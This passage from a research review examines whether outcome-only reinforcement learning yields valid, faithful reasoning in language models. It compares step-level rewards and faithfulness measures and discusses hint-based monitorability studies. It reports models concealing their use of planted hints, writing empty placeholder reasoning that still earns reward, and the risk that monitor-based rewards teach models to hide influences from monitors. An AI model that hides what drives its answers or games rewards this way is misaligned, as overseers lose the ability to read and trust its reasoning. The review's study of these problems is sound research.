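If every valid chain ends in the right answer, these numbers also contradict their expectation that invalid chains become less likely to reach the right answer as training goes on. Invalid chains would have been right 41% of the time before training and 89% afterwards. The accuracy gap between valid and invalid chains, which drives the improvement in reasoning, would have shrunk from 59 percentage points to 11. The model seems to have become much better at choosing between "true" and "false" without a valid derivation.

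In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out which. With eight characters there are 256 possible answers, so guessing rarely works. The outcome-only model's reasoning was sound much more often on these puzzles than on ProverQA. This fits the earlier prediction that a final-answer reward encourages valid reasoning more strongly when answers are hard to guess, although the tasks also differ in other ways. The model's reasoning was sound less often as the number of characters grew, perhaps because longer solutions offer more chances to make a mistake.

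The comparison has two limitations that matter for deductive honesty. Chen, Zhou and Zhang removed every question labelled "Uncertain", so neither model learned when to abstain. The two models also used different prompts and formats. The outcome-only model reasoned freely in prose, while the other had to list small steps that each used fewer than five premises. Some of the gain in soundness may come from the step-by-step format rather than the reward.

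### Comparing models that use the same format

Zhang and colleagues avoided the second problem by giving every model the same structured format, the same formal premises and the same preliminary training in how to use the format. Their method, PROOF-R1, also differs from PRoSFI in scoring each step separately:

- 0 for a badly formed step
- 0.1 for a well-formed step that doesn't follow from what it cites
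- 0.3 for a step that follows but fails the rule check, or adds nothing new
- 1.0 for a step that passes every check

PROOF-R1 treats repeated conclusions, restated premises and tautologies as adding nothing. It also subtracts a running average for the rule the step names from each step's score, because some rules are harder to apply than others. The average starts at 0.5 and stays between 0.3 and 0.7.

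The final answer still matters, but only for the steps that lead to it. Starting from the answer, a program traces back through the steps and premises that each step cites. Steps on this trail receive the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole response, and steps off the trail receive none. The two parts are then combined:

$$A_{\text{step}} = 3\,(\text{step score} - \text{running average}) + m\,\hat{A}_{\text{answer}}$$

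Here m is 1 for a step on the trail and 0 for any other step.

In the heating example, each step of rollout A would get 3 × (1 − 0.5) + 1.22 = +2.72, before some further adjustments. B's first step would get 3 × (0.1 − 0.5) + 1.22 = +0.02. B's later steps would get the same, because they depend on a conclusion the checker rejected. Unlike PRoSFI, this method can distinguish good steps from bad ones even if no rollout in the group is fully valid.

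Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ProverQA and measured the share of individual steps that pass each check:

| Training | Right answers | Steps that follow | Steps that also pass the rule check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only GRPO | 47.3% | 68.1% | 12.5% |
| PRoSFI (reimplemented) | 59.6% | 62.6% | 15.2% |
| PROOF-R1 | 62.8% | 70.2% | 41.2% |

Before training, 67.6% of the model's steps were valid and 18.9% also passed the rule check. Outcome-only training therefore left step validity almost unchanged and made the model worse at applying the rules it named. It also increased the average response length from 354 tokens to 836, while PROOF-R1's responses stayed at about 355 tokens.

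PROOF-R1's main advantage is in the rule check. On step validity alone, it beats outcome-only training by two percentage points. The gap is larger on the hard problems, where PROOF-R1 scores 58.7% and outcome-only training scores 48.9%.

The outcome-only baseline also appears to have trained badly. It answered only 23.5% of hard problems correctly, worse than random guessing, whereas Chen, Zhou and Zhang's outcome-only model answered 91.3% correctly. The two teams used different training settings and test problems, but a model that gets so few answers right is weak evidence of what successful outcome-only training does to reasoning.

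A second experiment avoids this weakness. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, with and without the step scores. Without them, training still rewarded right answers, but only through the steps on the trail, so it was close to outcome-only. On hard problems, adding the step scores raised accuracy from 90.3% to 92.6%. The share of steps that followed from what they cited rose from 82.5% to 93.6%, and the share that also passed the rule check rose from 57.7% to 90.2%.

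A gap of 11 percentage points per step can make a large difference to how often a whole derivation is valid. If errors were independent, a five-step chain would be fully valid 38% of the time at the lower rate and 72% at the higher one. These figures are only a rough guide, because one rejected step causes later ones to fail, so the errors are not independent.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how each part of the reward changes the 7B model's parameters. The angle between the update that favours valid steps and the update that favours right answers was 97 degrees in the early layers and 127 degrees in the last layer. Above 90 degrees, a small update toward one goal works against the other. This result comes from one model, but it is evidence against the idea that rewarding right answers automatically rewards valid steps.

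### Crediting parts of a response

*VeriLogic* scores larger units than single steps. Each response has three parts, one arguing that the statement is true, one that it is false and one that its truth is unknown. Each part includes a verdict of "supported" or "unsupported", and the response ends with a final answer. The whole response earns a reward for the right answer and the correct format. Each part can also earn three rewards of its own:

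- one for the right verdict, according to the known label
- one for a proof that Lean accepts (not available for the "unknown" part)
- one for consistency between the verdict, the proof and the final answer

Training compares each part with the same part of the other rollouts and adds the resulting advantage only to that part's tokens. Suppose the model correctly judges a statement true and marks the "true" part as supported, but its proof fails. The "true" part then earns the reward for the right verdict but not the other two rewards.

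On an unanswerable question, however, a model can mark the first two parts as unsupported and the third as supported without searching for a proof. It then earns every available reward except the one for a proof, which it couldn't have earned honestly. VeriLogic therefore rewards abstention much as an outcome-only reward does, and is similarly poor at distinguishing a thorough search from giving up early.

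*VeriLogic* compares its method with outcome-only training by accuracy, so its results say little about step validity. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B over six logic datasets:

| Version | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No training, ordinary text | 80.7% |
| No training, with formal premises | 90.0% |
| GRPO with random rewards | 91.9% |
| GRPO with outcome-only rewards | 92.7% |
| VeriLogic training | 93.7% |
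| VeriLogic training, plus repair of failed proofs | 96.5% |

Supplying the formal premises helped most. Training with outcome-only rewards did less than one percentage point better than training with random ones, which suggests that it taught the model little about the task. VeriLogic's training added one more point. The rest of its lead over the outcome-only model came from letting the model revise rejected proofs up to three times using Lean's feedback, which the outcome-only model couldn't do.

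Accuracy did depend on where the credit was placed, though. It fell to 72.8% when the researchers swapped the advantages for the "true" and "false" parts. When they spread each part's advantage over the whole response, accuracy was 90.8%, lower than with the outcome-only reward.

#### Steps supported by documents

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, applied a similar idea to questions that require combining facts from several documents. They call a step faithful if the information it uses comes from the documents needed for the answer. This is closer to step validity than to faithfulness as defined here, because it concerns whether the step is supported, not what caused the answer. It is also looser than a solver's check. Rollout B's claim about the lift starts from a relevant premise, so a check on sources might accept it even though the conclusion doesn't follow.

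Their reward for the answer depends on how the model performed before training. If it was right with frequency x and gave wrong answers with frequency y, a right answer scores y, a wrong one scores −x, and needlessly refusing scores 0. Correctly refusing an unanswerable question counts as a right answer. On one dataset, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with x at 59.2% and y at 16.3%, so attempting an answerable question has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the chance of being right is above 59.2/(59.2 + 16.3), or 78%.

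The second part of the method changes which steps the advantage applies to. In the setting that worked best, training reinforces only the supported steps of a response with a positive advantage, and penalises only the unsupported steps of a response with a negative advantage. It would therefore not penalise a sound step in a response that ends badly, such as the opening of rollout C.

During FaithRL training, the 7B Qwen model's share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while under outcome-only GRPO it did not rise meaningfully. Across three test sets, the FaithRL model gave right answers 82.4% of the time and wrong answers 7.3% of the time, compared with 82.8% and 14.4% for the outcome-only model. The task is different from ProverQA, but the pattern is the same, with similar numbers of right answers and much better support for the steps.

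Both parts of the method were necessary. Changing the step weights without changing the answer reward lowered the share of right answers to 77.8%, so better steps don't automatically produce better answers.

### Why process rewards may have failed for Liu and colleagues

Liu and colleagues tried many process rewards on their deductive tasks and reported that none worked. The successes above don't contradict this, because they came from models that could already do part of the task.

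Before training, the 7B model of Chen, Zhou and Zhang gave a sound response 9% of the time. If it was equally likely to do so on every question, 53% of its groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one sound response that PRoSFI could reward more highly. For the 3B model of Liu and colleagues, the earlier estimate was that only about 3% of groups on answerable GraphLA questions would contain even a right answer. In the rest of those groups, a reward like PRoSFI would give every well-formed response 0.1, and every advantage would be zero.

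A process reward could be harmful when some training questions are unanswerable. A response that says "Unknown" without attempting a derivation contains no invalid steps. If the reward requires only a right answer and no failed steps, this response earns full marks on an unanswerable question, while a model that searches carefully risks losing marks for an arithmetic slip. The reward would then speed up the collapse into "Unknown" that Liu and colleagues observed. This problem did not arise for PRoSFI because its training data had no unanswerable questions. Zhang and colleagues defined their task so that the premises always entail one of the options.

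Rewarding each valid step, regardless of the final answer, would give a weak model something to learn from, but it could also reward useless work. On GraphLA, for example, a model can correctly calculate the price of a dish that has nothing to do with the question. PROOF-R1 gives such a step the step reward but not the answer reward.

The checker must also be able to read the steps. When Chen, Zhou and Zhang asked for full Lean proofs but kept the same reward levels, only 13.8% of responses to hard problems earned the maximum reward, and 33.1% were sound, compared with 76.1% for the simpler list of steps. The models that Liu and colleagues trained were smaller and worked from ordinary sentences, so they may have had more trouble producing steps that a program could check.

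Implementation details also seem to matter a great deal. Chen, Zhou and Zhang had not released their code, so Zhang and colleagues rebuilt PRoSFI from its description. The model trained with their version gave more right answers than one trained only on outcomes, but a smaller share of its steps followed from what they cited (62.6% compared with 68.1%). The original PRoSFI had raised soundness by 54 percentage points. The two studies use different measures, but the reward worked much less well in the second set-up and could easily fail in another.

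The lack of early success is probably the most important of these explanations, because Easy-to-Hard training enabled two of the three models to learn GraphLA without step rewards. A fairer test of step rewards would start with one of those two models, once it can solve the full problems. On GraphLA, a program could check each step by solving the equation it cites. Comparing further training with and without step rewards would then show whether the rewards improve the written calculations of a model that already gets most answers right.

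## Testing whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

A solver can confirm that every step of a proof follows, but not that the model used the proof to reach its answer. Rewarding the model for steps that pass such a check doesn't fix this, because the model can learn to write valid proofs of answers it has already chosen.

A difference between the written reasoning and the model's actual method matters when that method fails. Suppose a model has learned to recognise unanswerable GraphLA questions by counting sentences, and writes a valid calculation whenever it judges from the count that an answer exists. The calculations would pass every check, but readers couldn't tell from them that the model relies on the count, or that it will misjudge a question with an extra sentence.

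Researchers can alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or alter the question and see whether the reasoning mentions the influence of that change.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Yu and colleagues stop a model partway through its reasoning and make it answer immediately. If the model is already as likely to give its eventual answer as it would be after finishing, the remaining text made little difference. Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), repeats this test after every token.

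Let q be the question, t₁ to t_T the tokens of the reasoning, and y the answer the model eventually gave. Let p_k be the probability of y when the model has seen only the first k tokens of its reasoning. Then

$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k\,\|\,p_T),\qquad p_k=p(y\mid q,t_1,\dots,t_k).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, giving the answer y or giving some other answer, so the divergence is

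$$\mathrm{JS}(p\,\|\,r)=H\!\left(\frac{p+r}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p)+H(r)}{2},\qquad H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for opposite certainties.

Here is an invented calculation for the heating question. Two models write the same valid reasoning and answer "yes". To keep it short, there are four cut points instead of one per token:

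| Reasoning seen so far ends with | Model 1: probability of "yes" | JS | Model 2: probability of "yes" | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana is at work," | 0.20 | 0.572 | 0.97 | 0.004 |
| "so the office is open." | 0.50 | 0.279 | 0.98 | 0.001 |
| "The office is open," | 0.90 | 0.032 | 0.98 | 0.001 |
| "so the heating is on." | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| **Average (CIR)** | | **0.22** | | **0.002** |

Model 2 had all but settled on "yes" after four words, so its proof is valid but had almost no effect on the answer.

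CIR scores are hard to compare between tasks with different kinds of answers. A model that is evenly split between "yes" and "no" until the last token, and then certain, scores at most about 0.31. A model that starts with a one-in-41 guess at a GraphLA price can score up to about 0.92. A CIR of 0.2 could therefore mean strong dependence on the reasoning in a yes-or-no task and weak dependence in GraphLA.

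The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether the text contains enough information for someone else to reach the answer. A program first deletes the answer from the reasoning wherever it appears word for word, leaving a cleaned text t′. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, then follows this text to an answer twice, once with the question and once without:

$$\text{SR}=\mathbf{1}\big[\,\hat y(q,t')=\hat y(t')\,\big]$$

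Here ŷ is the second model's answer, and SR is 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they differ. If the reasoning is vague, it lacks information that the question supplies, so the two answers tend to differ.

Yu and colleagues call SR permissive, because a text can score 1 without containing every necessary step. SR also doesn't test whether the reasoning is valid. Rollout B, which claimed that the lift must be running because Ana is at work, leads a reader to the heating as clearly as a sound proof does. SR seems poorly suited to yes/no questions, because a reader who sees only the reasoning may not know what question "yes" would answer.

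### Outcome-only training on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues chose 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 puzzle and problem generators whose answers a program can score. They picked tasks that Qwen2.5-3B could sometimes solve before this training, and preferred tasks with many possible answers over yes/no tasks. For each task, they trained a separate copy of the model with GRPO on 20,000 examples, allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning per response.

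Accuracy improved, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. At the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. Tasks that began with high scores tended to end with high scores. The rank correlation between starting and final scores was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR, where 1 would mean that the order of the tasks stayed the same.

Outcome-only training did not consistently make the reasoning more or less important. On about half of the tasks, CIR did not fall.

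#### Learning the same tasks without reasoning

A low CIR could mean that cutting the text short is a bad test. To check this, Yu and colleagues trained the model again on the same tasks with a prompt that made it answer immediately.

On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this model did about as well as the one that reasoned. Its final accuracy was on average 5 percentage points higher. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, training with reasoning gave an 18-point advantage. The second experiment doesn't involve cutting any text, so its results are good evidence that the written reasoning was unnecessary on tasks where both measures were low.

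It also explains why the reward failed to improve the reasoning on those tasks, since useful and useless text earned the same.

#### Large gains in accuracy

CIR and SR both rose reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Across all tasks, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in SR (0.57) but not significantly with gains in CIR (0.17). So a model can write clearer solutions as it improves without depending on them more.

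The 50-point mark is not a sharp boundary. In a further experiment on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

One solution from that experiment shows why these measures can't replace checking each step. The problem is to find the area between y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|, which is a square with an area of 4.5. The trained model reaches the right answer through concrete calculations, but it uses the wrong shape. It describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and calculates ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5.

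If the pattern holds for Liu and colleagues' tasks, CIR and SR should change differently on their two datasets. Easy-to-Hard training raised the 3B model's accuracy on answerable GraphLA questions from 0.7% to 99%, a gain large enough that CIR and SR should rise too. On GraphLI, a model that starts near 50% can gain at most 50 points, and the 3B model gained about 40. This is only a prediction, because nobody has measured CIR or SR on either dataset.

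#### The logic puzzles

Several of the 40 tasks are deductive. In mini sudoku, the solver fills a 4×4 grid so that every row, column and 2×2 block contains the numbers 1 to 4. Futoshiki adds "greater than" and "less than" signs between cells. In both, the answer must follow from the clues, as in GraphLA.

After outcome-only training, CIR and SR were close to zero on eight tasks, including both puzzles. Their average CIR fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 and average SR from about 0.2 to below 0.1, while accuracy rose to about 30%. In its reasoning on a mini sudoku puzzle, the trained model states the rules and says it will deduce the missing numbers, but it fills in no cell. On futoshiki, it writes only that the player needs to solve the puzzle. A 3B Llama model from Meta ended up copying the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions instead of writing any reasoning.

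A third deductive task is about family relationships. In one question, Lucas and Eleanor are married and have a child called James, and the model has to work out how Lucas is related to James. The trained model writes that Lucas is the father of James and is therefore James's father. The reasoning is true, but it repeats the answer instead of deriving it.

Puzzles like sudoku may have a lower CIR because the answer is a whole grid. The model can work the grid out cell by cell while writing it, and CIR doesn't count that text as reasoning. A GraphLA answer is a single number, which leaves less room to calculate after the reasoning ends. The sudoku result therefore doesn't show that a model could solve a nine-equation price question without writing out its reasoning first.

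The results also vary with model size. With 1.5 billion parameters, most tasks ended with low CIR and SR. With 7 billion, SR generally rose, but some tasks still had a CIR near zero. Under the same reward, larger models may write more checkable reasoning without their answers depending on it.

### Adding the measures to the reward

Yu and colleagues next added either SR or CIR to the reward for a right answer, in separate runs:

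$$r=r_{\text{answer}}+\alpha\,\text{SR}\qquad\text{or}\qquad r=r_{\text{answer}}+\beta\,\text{CIR}.$$

To save computing time, they calculated CIR at ten cut points. The best results came with α and β both at 1.

Each reward raised the measure it targeted and usually the other as well, while final accuracy stayed close to that of outcome-only training. Three more runs with the CIR reward gave similar final accuracy, although the model learned more slowly at first. On tasks where the starting model was almost never right, neither reward reliably raised accuracy, which is expected because the rewards contain no information about the task.

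A model could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, which would make the question redundant for the reader. Yu and colleagues therefore also removed any paraphrase of the question and rescored the texts. The improvement remained, so copying doesn't explain all of it. The reasoning also contained more intermediate results and explicit calculations.

But the clearer reasoning was not always correct. In one task, the model must find the smallest number of swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. After training with the CIR reward, it wrote two lists of unexplained three-digit numbers and gave the answer 557, which appears in neither list. After training with the SR reward, the model still announced a deduction in a mini sudoku puzzle without making one. Neither measure checks the steps, so these rewards can't replace a solver.

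#### Dependence on text and dependence on its content

Cutting the reasoning short removes information, and it also makes the model answer after an unfinished text, which is an unusual input for it. Either change could alter the answer.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, separated the two effects in a task where Qwen3-8B reads part of a group conversation and decides whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. The right decision is usually to stay silent. Cutting the model's reasoning in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, and replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%.

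The filler is unrelated to the conversation, so the 40.3% measures how often decisions change when irrelevant text replaces the reasoning. Without any reasoning, this model decides to speak almost every time, and disrupting its reasoning shifts its decisions back towards speaking. Keeping half of the real reasoning preserved 12.6 percentage points more of the original decisions than filler did, so the content mattered, but less than the 27.7% alone might suggest.

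A second test supports the same conclusion. Mendi and Bent trained linear probes to predict the decision from the model's internal activations, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before the reasoning began, the score was 0.66, barely above the 0.63 a classifier scored using only the words of the conversation. It stayed near that level for three-quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.98 at the end. This model seems to form its decision while it writes, unlike Model 2 in the heating example. The same test on full conversations found some sign of the decision earlier, so the result depends partly on the input.

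They also tried rewarding the model for relying on its written reasoning. A correct decision received a 30% larger reward if the model would have decided differently from a shortened version of the reasoning. After three runs with this bonus, the effect of content was 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points. After three runs that rewarded only correct decisions, it was 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points. All six were below the untrained model's 12.6 points, and runs with the same reward differed so much that comparing a single run of each would have been misleading.

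Mendi and Bent suggest that the bonus failed because a model can earn it by depending on the presence of reasoning, regardless of its content. CIR has the same weakness, since it compares full reasoning with shortened reasoning and includes no filler. The rise in CIR that Yu and colleagues achieved may therefore partly reflect a stronger dependence on having some text. They have better evidence that the text became more informative, because SR also rose and the increase remained after paraphrases were removed.

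### Planting a hint

Cutting the reasoning short can't reveal an influence that the text leaves out, so researchers introduce an influence themselves and check whether it appears in the reasoning. They ask a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should include the hint as a reason for the answer.

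In a deductive task, a model can faithfully report that it followed the hint and still make an invalid inference, because a professor's opinion about the heating is not one of the four premises. The hint test also can't show whether the written reasoning is faithful on questions where the model ignores the hint.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, used such hints to follow monitorability during training. Monitorability is how well an observer who reads the written reasoning can detect what drove the model's behaviour. Their observer, or monitor, is another language model that judges whether a planted hint influenced the answer. The score for each question is

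$$\text{score}=\min\!\left(\frac{d}{(p_1-p_0)/p_1},\,1\right)\times\sqrt{c_0\,c_1}.$$

The symbols mean:

- **p₁** and **p₀** are the shares of responses that give the hinted answer with and without the hint.
- **d** is the share of hint-matching responses, among those with the hint, in which the monitor detects its influence.
- **c₀** is the share of responses without a hint that the monitor correctly clears.
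- **c₁** is the same share for responses that saw the hint but gave another answer.

Suppose the model gives the hinted answer 60% of the time with the hint and 10% without it. About one in six of the hint-matching answers would have occurred anyway, so the monitor can be expected to detect at most five in six. If it detects half of all hint-matching answers, the first factor is 0.5/0.833, or 0.6. If it also correctly clears 90% of the responses in each of the other two groups, the score is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

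#### Early gains that depend on the training data

Xiong and colleagues trained two models that could already write long reasoning, a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-4B. They used GRPO for 800 steps with a reward for correct answers and a small bonus for format. These are the changes in monitorability, averaged over both models and tests in science, code and general knowledge:

| Training questions | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
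|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Maths | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, and then scores levelled off. The table probably overstates the early improvement, because it compares the best score in the first 300 steps with a single starting score. Random variation alone would make the best of several scores look like a gain.

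The differences between rows matter more for deduction. Training that included instruction-following questions, which ask for responses that meet stated constraints, gave the largest early gains. Training Qwen3-4B on science questions slightly lowered its monitorability on science and lowered it considerably on code. The reward was right-or-wrong in every case, so the effect of an outcome-only reward depends on the questions. None of the training sets consisted of deductive problems with an option to abstain.

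Accuracy and monitorability were positively correlated for some combinations of model and subject and negatively correlated for others, so higher accuracy did not reliably come with higher monitorability.

An earlier study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), tested models with planted hints and found a plateau. Xiong and colleagues cite it for the finding that monitorability rises early in ordinary outcome-based training and then stalls.

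#### Logic puzzles and difficulty

Xiong and colleagues' tests included 200 small, 200 medium and 200 large puzzles from ZebraLogic, in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. For both models, monitorability fell as the puzzles got larger.

They suggest that a model can work out a small puzzle in its text, but on a large one it uses the hint without explaining how it reached the answer. If so, the written reasoning is least faithful on the long deductions where a reader most needs it. Hard tasks may force a model to use its written reasoning when it has no other way to reach the answer, but a hint gives it one, and a model that can't finish the deduction has more reason to use it.

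Monitorability also varied with the difficulty of the training questions. The 1.5B model averaged 0.39 after training on easy maths problems, 0.36 after medium ones and 0.21 after hard ones. The model rarely found a right answer to the hard problems, so the reward gave it little to learn from.

#### Whether the gains come from using the reasoning

Xiong and colleagues examined the models' attention to find the source of the gains in monitorability. Versions of a model were more monitorable when their reasoning and answers attended more to the question, and often less monitorable when their answers attended more to the reasoning. The researchers conclude that the gains come mainly from narrower, more predictable responses and closer attention to the prompt, not from stronger reliance on the reasoning.

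A hint is part of the prompt, so a model that attends closely to the prompt may mention hints more often without using its reasoning any more than before. But attention is weak evidence about causes, and the results of another test only partly fit this explanation. The researchers replaced the conclusion of a model's reasoning with a different one and checked whether the answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, versions that scored well on hints also tended to follow the altered conclusion. For the 1.5B model, the link varied between subjects. The safest conclusion is that rising monitorability does not establish greater reliance on the reasoning.

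*Faithfulness as Information Flow* reports a similar conflict between measures. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time, and a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so 54.3% of the time. Yet blocking access to the reasoning changed Qwen3-8B's answer probabilities less than the distilled model's. The paper treats this as a fault in the blocking measure, and Qwen3-8B did rank as more dependent on its reasoning under a second measure, based on gradients. The conflict may also be partly real, since a model can disclose a hint without depending on the rest of its reasoning.

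#### Training that makes admissions rarer

Other experiments found that outcome-only training makes models less likely to admit following a hint. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two models of about 14 billion parameters on 1,250 reasoning questions, some of them logical deduction puzzles. When they rewarded only correct answers, accuracy on four test sets rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points, while the share of hint-driven answer changes that the models acknowledged fell by 1.8 points.

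They also tried a reward for reasoning that others can follow. They cut a model's reasoning at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, gave the pieces to three "listener" models, and rewarded the first model when the listeners reached its answer. Their full method, REMUL, adds fine-tuning on correct answers. Here are the results for Qwen3-14B on the two logic test sets, with accuracy first and the share of hints acknowledged second:

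| Training | ZebraLogic | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% / 67.3% | 75.3% / 63.0% |
| Correct answers only | 38.3% / 65.7% | 77.8% / 62.1% |
| Listener agreement only | 28.9% / 70.6% | 74.5% / 67.1% |
| REMUL | 35.7% / 70.1% | 77.3% / 64.6% |

The fall from correctness training is small on both sets. FOLIO has only 202 questions, so 0.9 points is fewer than two responses. For the other model, Phi-4, the share on ZebraLogic hardly changed. A program counted the acknowledgements by looking for particular words, so it could have missed some and wrongly counted others. The results are better evidence that outcome-only training fails to increase acknowledgements than that it reduces them on logic problems.

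*Faithfulness as Information Flow* found a clearer decline in mathematics. A 7B Qwen model was trained on maths problems without hints and then tested with wrong hints. As outcome-only training went on, the model mentioned the wrong hint less often in responses that followed it. Part of this decline could come from a change in which questions are counted. A model that improves at maths may need hints only on the questions it finds hardest, and the ZebraLogic results suggest that models admit to using hints less often on harder questions.

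That can't explain the whole result, because a second model followed wrong hints about as often and kept mentioning them. It was trained with the same reward, but only the reasoning tokens contributed directly to its parameter updates. The two models were about equally accurate without hints. An outcome-only reward therefore doesn't necessarily make a model use hints without mentioning them, and how training turns the reward into an update also matters.

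Rewarding reasoning based on a monitor's assessment is riskier because it can teach a model to hide what the monitor is meant to detect, as Xiong and colleagues note from earlier work.

### Monitorability in a released model

In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. The statement shows that monitorability does not automatically improve as models become more capable. But the decrease can't be attributed to outcome-only rewards, because developers commonly train leading models in several stages with different data and rewards, and one release can differ from the last in many ways at once.

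In smaller experiments, Xiong and colleagues changed monitorability by changing the subject or difficulty of the training questions while keeping the same kind of reward. Raising the maximum response length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens during maths training also lowered average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29. So to attribute a decrease to outcome-only rewards, a developer would need to train the same model twice on the same questions, with the same limits, and change only whether the reward depends on the reasoning.

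## Adding reference solutions to training

An outcome-only reward can reinforce only what the model writes. It gives training nothing to reinforce when no rollout finds the right price, and it can't supply a better solution when a careless rollout happens to be right. A reference trajectory, which is a correct worked solution from outside the model, could help with both problems. Liu and colleagues' training method, Anchor, adds one to every group of rollouts.

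### How the reference solutions are built

The program that generates a question stores how the question's statements connect, so it can also write the solution. It runs a depth-first search, which follows one line of inference as far as it goes, then backs up and tries the next. The search covers every connection and follows the branch that leads to the queried statement last.

In the ramen question described earlier, such a search starts from the 17-dollar crab cake and finds prices of 40, 39, 36 and 44 dollars. The 44-dollar dish also appears in two equations that don't lead to the ramen. The search solves those first, getting 29 and 26 dollars. By the time it reaches the ramen, it has found the prices of four of the five distractors. The fifth depends on the price of the ramen, so the search can only solve it afterwards.

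If the statement linking the 36-dollar dish to the 44-dollar dish is missing, the same search finds 17, 40, 39 and 36 dollars and then stops, because every remaining equation involves two dishes whose prices haven't been found. A solution that lists those four prices and shows that nothing else follows justifies the answer "Unknown". It serves the same purpose as the closures in Bottman and Oblomkov's Datalog questions.

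### What the reference changes in an update

The reference solution joins the model's five rollouts to make a group of six. It gets a reward and an advantage like any other member, and the update treats it as if the model had written it.

Suppose that right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, and that k of the model's own five rollouts are right. The reference is always right, so the average reward is (k + 1)/6, and the advantage of the reference is

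$$\hat A^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{5-k}{k+1}}.$$

| Right answers among the model's five | Reference | Each right rollout | Each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.24 | none | −0.45 |
| 1 | +1.41 | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| 2 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 |
| 4 | +0.45 | +0.45 | −2.24 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | none |

The method is meant for the case in the top row, where all five of the model's attempts fail. Under plain GRPO, the attempts get equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from them. Anchor instead trains the model toward the reference solution and away from what it wrote.

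This matters most for a model that answers "Unknown" to everything. On an answerable GraphLA question, all five of its rollouts are wrong, so each "Unknown" gets an advantage of −0.45 and the reference's worked calculation gets +2.24. On an unanswerable question, all six answers, including the reference, are right and nothing changes. Training therefore only pushes the model away from always answering "Unknown". The reference also gets around the narrow sampling settings that may have kept prices out of the plain GRPO runs, because it puts a price in the group even if the model would not have sampled one.

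The bottom row shows a weakness if the aim is honest reasoning, because the reference has no influence once all five rollouts are right, however they got there. A model that gives up early on an unanswerable question and writes "Unknown" five times isn't trained toward the exhaustive search in the reference. It could still learn this search from answerable questions, where the reference solutions also use it. But Anchor doesn't correct bad reasoning that ends in right answers, and in the middle rows a lucky guess gets exactly the same advantage as the reference.

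If a model guessed evenly on GraphLI, where guessing is right half the time, the reference solution would have an average advantage of 0.89. If the model reached 90% accuracy by any method, including a shortcut, that average would fall to 0.21.

These figures leave out the length term in the reward. If that term penalises every token, a long reference solution in a group of short correct answers could get an advantage as low as −2.24, and training would make the model less likely to produce that thorough solution.

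#### The imitation term

Liu and colleagues prove that the reference adds something close to supervised fine-tuning to the GRPO update. The derivation is short. In the GRPO objective, a token with a positive advantage contributes its probability ratio w times that advantage until clipping stops it. The denominator of w, the token's probability before the update, is fixed, so

$$\nabla w_t = w_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t}),$$

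where x is the question, y* is the reference solution, and π is the probability that the model gives to the next token. Averaging over the tokens of the reference and over the G members of the group gives the extra term

$$\frac{\hat A^{*}}{G\,|y^{*}|}\sum_{t}\alpha_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t}),$$

in which α equals w as long as w is at most 1 + ε, and 0 after that.

Supervised fine-tuning on the same solution uses the same sum, but with every α equal to 1 and without the factor Â*/G. At the first update w is 1, so Anchor's extra term is the fine-tuning gradient multiplied by Â*/G. This factor is 2.24/6, or 0.37, when all five of the model's attempts fail. It is 0.07 when four succeed and zero when all five do. The extra term therefore trains the model to imitate the solution most strongly on questions it can't do.

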